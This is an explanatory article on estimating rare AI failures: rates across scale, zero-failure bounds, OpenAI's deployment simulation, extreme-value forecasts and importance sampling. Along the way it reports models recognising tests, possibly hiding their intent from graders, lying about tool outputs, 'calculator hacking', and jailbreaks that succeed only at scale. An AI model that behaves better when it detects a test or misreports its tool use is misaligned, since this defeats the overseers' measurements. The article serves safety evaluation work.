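# When rare or small AI failures can be ignored in risk assessment

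## What makes an AI failure small, and what it means to ignore it

Risk assessment means working out in advance what harm a product or activity may do. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) divides this task into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. The list could always be longer, because a chatbot may garble a sentence, invent a court case, help someone make a poison, or fail in a way nobody has imagined. Time and money are limited, so every assessment leaves out some failures, usually because assessors judge them to be small.

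A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by drawing each next piece from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Developers can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the questions it will get after release. People also use "small" for three different properties of a failure, often without noticing which one they mean.

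### Rare, low-dose and low-magnitude

A rare failure has a low probability per use, whatever its severity. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, describes a hypothetical jailbreaking technique (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) that seems ineffective over thousands of attempts in testing but works after about a million in the real world. If the model then gives a workable recipe for a weapon, the failure is severe even though the model refused every earlier attempt.

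Low-dose exposure is exposure to a small amount of whatever causes the harm. In a long conversation with a chatbot, the length can be the cause. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the messages accumulate. Someone who asks two questions and leaves has had a low dose, which could mean either no risk or only a lower risk.

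Low-magnitude harm is small each time it occurs, however often that is. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 risky prompts to four models a hundred times each, at the setting that makes a model's output least random, and had an automated judge label every answer. GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's models, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. A gibberish answer wastes a few seconds of the reader's day, which is about as slight as a failure gets. The same model gave harmful answers 1.26% of the time. (The prompts came from a safety benchmark, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.)

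In that one model, the slight failure was almost five times as common as the serious one. The three properties vary separately, so a failure can be rare but serious, or constant but slight. Knowing that it is small in one respect gives no information about the others.

### Rate, scale and severity

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by some unit of use, such as a response. Write p for that rate, n for the number of uses and s for the average severity of a failure. Then:

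- expected failures = n × p
- expected loss = n × p × s
- chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The last formula works backwards from success. One use passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. Whatever remains is the chance that at least one of them fails. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), so only the product of rate and scale matters. Suppose that one response in a million fails:

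| Responses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A million responses contain one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none and a 26% chance that they contain two or more. With a billion responses, the chance of no failures is less than one in 10^400.

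Anthropic contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployment that may handle billions of queries every day, a gap roughly as wide as the table's range. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) conclude that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent once the public has the model. The same effect occurs outside AI. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* calculates that one-in-a-million surprises should happen close to 100,000 times a year in the United States. A popular AI model is unusual because all the trials come from one product with the same set of defects.

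These formulas rest on partly different assumptions. Broadwater uses the expected count to extrapolate from test results to deployment, and calls it a first-order approximation that assumes independent responses under fixed conditions. The expected count doesn't actually need independence, because averages add up even when failures arrive together. The formula for the chance of at least one failure does need it. If failures came in batches of a thousand, a million responses would still contain one on average, but the chance of seeing any would drop from 63% to about 0.1%. Both formulas also assume that p is the same after release as it was in the test, which is less likely to hold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that hostile users, or merely unfamiliar inputs, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

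Multiplying a failure's frequency by its severity puts frequent slight failures and rare grave ones on one scale, which can correct a bad ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example about two fuel leaks. One fault spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Many organisations rank such hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that turns a frequency class and a severity class into a rating. The matrix in one American military standard rates the first fault a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first spills more fuel.

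But the product can also mislead. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) compares a loss of 1,000 at probability 0.1 with a loss of 200 at probability 0.5. Each has an expected loss of 100, but few people would treat them alike. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick rejected "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk. They preferred the whole curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each amount of damage. The far end of that curve is the tail, which covers the most extreme and least frequent values.

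The same difficulty arises in law. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that if regulators simply multiplied the two, an extreme harm with a low enough probability would count as a minimal risk. They doubt that the Act permits this, since it prohibits some practices for their severity alone.

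### Per response, per user, per year

How large a failure looks depends a good deal on the unit used to express its rate. Gasiola and colleagues compare the event "this interaction causes harm" with the event "some interaction causes harm during the year". The first has a low probability for most systems, but the probability of the second accumulates over all users and every day of the year.

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and more than 700 million people used the service each week. That is about 25 messages per user per week, or 1,300 a year. Suppose again that one response in a million fails. Over a year, about one user in 770 would encounter a failure, and the whole service would produce about 900,000 failures. All three figures describe the same failure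 rate, so a developer and a critic could each choose the one that suits their case without saying anything false.

A failure rate in one unit, such as responses, does not determine the rate in another, such as users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, so a constant failure rate per response becomes a rising rate per user even if the model stays the same. The rate per user also depends on how events are distributed among users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users (these are states of the users, not failures of the model). At 25 messages each, about 0.25% of users would show these signs if the messages containing them were spread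 evenly. The lower estimate of 0.07% suggests that such messages are concentrated among fewer people.

Some risks have no per-response rate. In May 2026, OpenAI described signs of self-harm that become clear only over time because they are spread across messages. A count of failed responses could be zero even when the conversation as a whole went badly wrong.

An average over questions can mislead in a similar way. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical questions. When the models answered without reference material, the mean rate of high-risk errors per question was 12.0%. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error, so a doctor who asked one of them that question would almost certainly get a high-risk answer.

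### Threshold and cut-off

So far p has been fixed. When the concern is low-dose exposure, p (or s) changes with the dose. The dose-response curve describes how the size or frequency of the effect depends on the amount of exposure, and it need not be a straight line. For example, Krisper notes that people perceive driving speed as a linear risk factor, although the actual risk rises with at least the square of the speed.

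A threshold is a dose below which there is no effect at all. The claim that a threshold exists is empirical, so evidence can support or refute it, and it is much stronger than a report that nobody detected an effect. A cut-off is a level of risk below which people following a decision rule stop counting the risk or acting on it. Somebody chooses the cut-off, so it may be prudent or reckless but not true or false.

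In the example of long conversations, someone who says "The safeguards never lapse before the twentieth message" is claiming that there is a threshold. A developer who says "We test only conversations of more than twenty messages" is setting a cut-off, and may do so to save money while believing nothing in particular about the first twenty messages. Ordinary usage blurs this distinction. When Gasiola and colleagues write of reducing risk below an "acceptable threshold", they mean a cut-off in the sense used here, since what is acceptable depends on what lawmakers will tolerate.

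Thresholds and cut-offs are open to different objections. A single well-attested harm below a supposed threshold disproves it. Whoever sets a cut-off already allows for some harm below it, so a critic has to show that there is too much. The de minimis principle, the rule that one may disregard a sufficiently small risk, supports having cut-offs but is not evidence that thresholds exist.

### Four things that "ignoring" can mean

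"Ignore" is as vague as "small". Ignoring a failure can mean not looking for it, not recording it, leaving it out of the risk total, or counting it but doing nothing about it. A reason that justifies one of these may not justify another.

One way to ignore a rare failure is not to estimate its probability, since estimates cost money. Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, the regulator judges how bad the harm could be and pays for estimates of probability only where it could be bad enough. This is defensible because the regulator can judge that the possible damage is limited without the missing data. Skipping the estimate because a failure "hardly ever happens" is not defensible, since nobody has checked how often it happens. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was not risky, because he didn't know that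 someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Companies can exploit this kind of ignorance by collecting little data and equating probability with observed frequency, which gives a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues class this as "risk hacking".

One way to ignore a failure is to notice it but not record it. This is reasonable if no one will ever use the record, which is hard to know beforehand. Under Broadwater's labels, Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers were counted. The ratio rose to 11.37 when failures to refuse were added, and fell to 2.49 when gibberish was added as well. A team that had logged only the harmful answers could not have calculated the other two ratios later.

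An assessor can ignore a failure by recording it but leaving it out of the total because it seems too small to change the result. The assessor then has to justify all the omissions together, since fifty omissions that each amount to 1% of the reported total would add 50% to it. Kaplan and Garrick answered a related objection, that no list of scenarios is ever complete, by adding a category called "other" with its own probability. An assessment could similarly include one line for small failures, with an upper bound on what all the omitted ones could add to the total.

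Ignoring a failure can mean counting it and deciding not to act, which is what people ordinarily mean by accepting a risk. This is justified when the burden of fixing the failure would outweigh the benefit, or when the fix would do harm of its own. As Gasiola and colleagues read it, the AI Act imposes no mandatory requirements on minimal-risk systems because the burden of regulation would outweigh the benefit, and even for high-risk systems it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero. A decision to accept a risk is easy to revisit because the failure rate is on record. A developer who accepted one expected failure a year at a million responses can see that the same rate means a thousand a year at a billion, and reconsider.

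## What a test without failures shows

A developer who accepts a failure because it is rare needs evidence that it is rare, and often the only evidence is a test in which it never occurred. Suppose a team gives a model 1,000 prompts and finds every response acceptable. The observed failure rate is zero, but many true rates could produce that result. If one response in 10,000 fails, a test of 1,000 prompts will still show no failures about 90% of the time.

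### The rule of three

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. To find the highest rate p that is still plausible, set (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent tests all pass, to 5% and solve for p:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because any rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 failures per 1,000 uses.

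| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 |

After n tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be high enough to cause about three failures in the next n uses, however large n is. A developer whose system is used a billion times a day would need three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of use, to rule out an average of more than one failure a day.

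The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% describes the method rather than the particular model, meaning that someone who applied the rule to many models would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. Using 4.6/n instead would reduce that to at most 1%.

### What the derivation assumes

The n in the formula counts independent tests. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with ten responses to each. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, ten responses to the same prompt amount to one test. Then n is 100, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%.

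The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs from which the tests came. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous. A clean result on those may be more reassuring than the formula suggests, but it gives no bound for inputs that nobody thought to include. Models can also often recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted its own conversations into tests and real use, it classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 1,000 tests without a failure put a bound only on its failure rate in tests.

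Finally, the bound assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the true rate can be twice the bound, or 6 per 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests. In general, the bound after n clean tests is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of failures that the grader catches. Clean tests give no information about d, so the developer has to measure it on known failures, and there may be few examples of a rare failure. Deception is especially hard to detect because graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

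A grader can also mistake good responses for failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 responses and the grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000, the test records ten false alarms for every real failure, and the measured failure rate mostly reflects grading errors.

### Software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs on which lives depend, such as those that control aircraft. A customary target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such reliability. Running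 several separately written programs together doesn't solve the problem, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

Self-driving cars pose the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far they would have to travel without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the required distance is 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

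This calculation assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, and a safer car would need even longer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a test without any injuries would need only a few million miles.

In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 10,000 vehicles could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

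Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck them, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Counting this death as one failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 counts every death regardless of blame, so excluding this one because the motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind would bias the comparison.

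According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It does have enough to support claims about more common harms. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Clubic reports 55 fewer of these serious crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Although 3 is a small count, even 9 would be far below 58.

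These are the company's own figures. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American insurers, covered 50 million miles up to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The institute first had to account for a difference in reporting, because human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even minor scrapes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles.

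Another objection to adding up miles in this way is that every software update or change in the operating environment could invalidate previous experience, as Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post. Waymo's total covers years of driving, so it probably combines many versions of the software. Counting all of it as evidence about the current version assumes that no update made the cars less safe. Developers of language models face the same problem with every new release, and OpenAI released at least four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

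### Prior beliefs and evidence about the mechanism

A stronger claim than 3/n needs information from outside the test. Bayesian statistics adds it through a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Each clean test then shifts weight towards the lower rates. A prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely adds almost nothing. After 1,000 clean tests, it puts 95% of the probability below 0.3%, the same figure as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It lowers the figure by more than a third, to 0.19%, even though both priors are supposed to be neutral.

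Evidence about the mechanism can change the estimate much more. A chatbot without access to email cannot send any, and checking its permissions establishes this better than a million tests would. Suppose an engineer has a less conclusive argument of this kind and thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain failure is impossible. If it is possible, the engineer considers every failure rate equally likely. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the failure is impossible rises from 50% to 99.9%. At a billion uses a day, the expected number of failures is then about 1,000 a day, compared with about a million for someone who started out considering every rate equally likely.

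Most of this improvement comes from the assumption about how often the failure would occur if the engineer is wrong. Treating every rate as equally likely means that the failure, if possible, would almost certainly be common, and 1,000 tests would have revealed it. If we instead assume that the failure, if possible, occurs once in 10,000 responses, the same clean tests raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to only 52.5%, and the expected number of failures falls from 50,000 a day to 47,500. Both calculations are correct. They differ only in what they assume about rare failures, and 1,000 tests are too few to check that assumption.

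A more modest prior is the failure rate of the model's previous version, which is a sensible first guess if the new version resembles it. OpenAI's researchers compared this guess with a purpose-built test.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests resemble real use. They take a past ChatGPT conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's output, and an automated audit searches for kinds not on that list. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the team can compare its forecast with what happened.

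The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Some 700,000 of these were real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release, which the study used to check the forecasts rather than replaying them. The sample excluded enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The audit of those 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance that such a result would rule out any new kind occurring in 0.003% or more of responses. The rule of three, which assumes that a single instance would be noticed, would have given 0.0004%. Their limit is higher because they assumed only that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, with a 5% chance of missing at least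 one. Under these assumptions, a kind can be ruled out only if it is common enough to appear about 20 times on average, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.003%.

Even the assumption about ten appearances rests on a single retrospective success with GPT-5.1, where the audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before release. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This behaviour was fairly common, so the success is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer ones. The limit also allows a large number of failures. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025, 0.003% would be about 70,000 responses a day.

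Forecasts made before release also cannot reliably detect failures below a certain rate, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well for known kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism.

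The size of the rate was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on the overall measure that the team had registered (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with a large change and in 3 of the 9 without one. Many rates had barely changed, so the previous rate was already a good prediction. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

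| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 responses) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and anyone relying on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a change in the wrong direction. A simulation of 10,000 conversations would probably have shown no calculator hacking, although 10,000 real conversations would have contained three or four cases.

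A larger sample would not have fixed this. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. They attributed most of the error to mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. They have since corrected one suspected cause, a difference in how the simulation generated responses. Until someone has checked the environment against real use, a simulation without failures may only show that the environment suppresses them.

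Real use also changes over time. In the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did from one model to the next. Adjustments that OpenAI made after release may explain some of the weekly variation. People outside the company also lack access to its recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

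### Failures that cluster

Using realistic prompts does not reduce the number of responses needed to measure rare failures. Engineers use "five nines" for a reliability of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million responses if the tester samples inputs at random. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduced this number by using a pattern in where models fail.

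In one study, researchers varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered almost all of them correctly, and their errors were concentrated in a few inputs. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

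The method starts with random versions and records which names and numbers appear in the failures. It then samples those more often over ten rounds and corrects the estimate for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. On one problem, it estimated the three models' failure rates at 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, differences that an ordinary benchmark would hardly detect. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than random testing. Most reductions were far smaller, and there was almost none on a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.59% of the time, where the errors were more spread out.

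The method needs failures to learn from. If none turn up, it continues to sample at random, and the tester is left with a clean test. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million samples, and for those Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053%. (The rule of three gives 0.0003%. They used a stricter two-sided 99% interval, for which the constant is 5.3.)

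When failures cluster on particular inputs, a clean result on a fixed benchmark is less reassuring. A benchmark normally contains each question with only one set of numbers. If that set doesn't include 2/7, the benchmark misses most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures on the golf-ball problem, however many times the tester repeats it. But a developer who has found the cluster can train the model on those inputs or add a safeguard for them.

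It is unclear how far these findings apply to dangerous failures. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it lost a majority vote among several responses, which filters out one-off errors that a user who asks once would still encounter. Each of their problems also has only a few numbers to vary and a single correct answer, so answers are easy to grade. A tester looking for conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm has no short list of things to vary and must decide case by case what counts as a failure.

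## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Asking a model each test question once shows only whether that answer was acceptable. The model might answer one question badly once in fifty attempts and another once in a billion, but a tester who asks each once will nearly always record two passes. Two kinds of method provide more information about rare failures. One measures how close each question comes to producing a failure and extrapolates from those that come closest. The other makes failures artificially common, counts them, and corrects the count for the artificial increase.

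### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that starts with the elicitation probability p, the chance that one fixed query produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model samples its answer. A tester can estimate p by asking the same query many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can also calculate p directly by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in turn. This calculation works even when p is too small to estimate with a feasible number of samples.

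A few queries usually account for most of the risk, so the method forecasts the highest p among many more queries than the test contained. All logarithms here are natural.

1. Measure p for every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
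4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

(The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line.)

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries start at p = 0.012% and the top 0.1% at p = 0.12%. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points alone:

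| Share of queries | p at the bottom of that group | −log p | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 0.012% | 9.03 | −2.20 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 0.12% | 6.73 | −1.91 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 0.67% | 5.01 | −1.61 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 2.4% | 3.73 | −1.32 |

The score rises by 0.29 each time the share of queries falls by a factor of ten, which puts the worst of 100,000 queries at about 2.4%. Extending the tenfold rise in p instead would give 12% for the worst of 100,000 and an impossible 120% for the worst of a million. The double logarithm avoids this because every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

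A query with a p of 2.4% will probably get a harmless answer if someone asks it once. But many other queries are only slightly less dangerous. If the line holds throughout the worst 1% of the 100,000 queries, those 1,000 queries would together produce about 0.65 harmful answers on average, which gives a nearly even chance of at least one. If the tester had asked each query in the original test once, the test would usually have found no harmful answers, and the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 300 harmful answers in 100,000.

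Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Just as averages of many observations tend to follow a bell curve whatever distribution the observations came from, the largest of many observations tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three types of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each fixed step up in score cuts the share of observations above that score by the same factor, which gives a straight line on a plot of log S against ψ.

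The theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a language model. Anthropic argues for the Gumbel distribution by analogy with training, where a model's error falls regularly as developers use more computing power. Taking the worst of more and more queries is also a kind of search, so its results might improve in a similar way. This makes the straight line plausible, but the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

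### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones.

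The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. However, its average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50 (about 250 for the log-normal method), so some of the misses must have been enormous. Many of the probabilities were also so small that errors in them don't matter in practice, such as estimating one failure in 10^30 attempts when the true rate is one in 10^32.

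Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had a p above 50% but some later query did, the method forecast this 75% of the time and would have falsely reassured a developer the other 25%.

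The method was less impressive when the researchers varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. When none of the test instructions had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the method's forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

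None of these forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. In the example above, this would put the worst query at about 32%, but nobody has checked a forecast that far out. The experiments also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas people who want a harmful answer will change their queries when the first ones fail.

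### When the forecast is too low

Even a perfectly accurate line would not give an upper limit on the worst score. By definition, one query in n scores above Q(n), so the worst of n queries exceeds it about 63% of the time. Anthropic's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, which suggests that they were biased upwards.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains this by splitting the forecast's error into parts. One part comes from fitting a line to a handful of top scores. On average, it makes the forecast too high for almost any practical choice of how many scores to fit and how far to extrapolate. Another part depends on the shape of the tail. If high scores thin out faster than a straight line implies, the forecast is higher still. If they thin out more slowly, this partly cancels the overestimate. An overestimate may lead a developer to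 spend more on safeguards than necessary, but it is unlikely to lead them to release a dangerous model.

The exception is when deployment includes a kind of dangerous query that the test set lacks. In the example above, suppose that one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time, and that no other query resembles it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries is still a worst p of 2.4% and about 0.65 harmful answers. But those 100,000 queries would include about five that use the trick, so the worst p would be 50%, and the trick alone would add 2.5 harmful answers.

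This exception matters most because nothing in the test reveals it. The ten highest scores may lie on a straight line because they all come from ordinary queries, and sampling more answers to the same queries would only measure that line more precisely. The exception is also realistic. Schwarzer and Niekum cite studies of red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, and these studies found that harmful prompts cluster into distinct types of attack. The rule of three applies to kinds of query as well as to failures, so a test of 1,000 queries may easily miss a kind that makes up less than 0.3% of use.

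Schwarzer and Niekum ran two small experiments on this problem. In the first, a program had to find its way across a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. A test set of 96 grids would contain no trap-filled grids about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 would contain three on average. In the second, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were unusually effective at extracting it. In one illustrative run, the worst prompt was forecast to have a 35% chance of success, but the actual chance was 93%.

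One remedy is to train the model until its failures become predictable. Without restrictions, this training often succeeded by raising many of the model's scores, which made them worse, so a restricted version blocked any change that would raise a score. In the password experiment, the restricted version cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold and made the worst prompts almost useless. But the training included the same types of attack as the final evaluation, with different passwords. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer could make a model predictable against a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

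They also measured answer length, toxicity and other properties in a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The shape of the tail varied greatly between measures and with the size of the test. A correction that improves the forecast for one kind of failure may therefore worsen it for another.

### Importance sampling

The other family of methods makes the failure common before measuring it. Kim and colleagues applied one such method, importance sampling, to the numbers in school mathematics problems, but it also works on a model's answers. The tester samples answers from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

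Let P(x) be the probability that the released model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After drawing k answers from the proposal, the tester calculates:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/q(x) over all k answers

Each harmful answer counts as a fraction of a failure. If the released model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million and the proposal gives it with probability one in a hundred, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the proposal are harmful and that they count as 1/5,000 of a failure on average. The estimated failure rate is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 answers from the released model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

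Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To measure how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query, they first put 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each query at its least random setting, 1.6% of the queries received a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each query at a more random setting, 74.0% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of answers. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per query, but less safe after 1,000.

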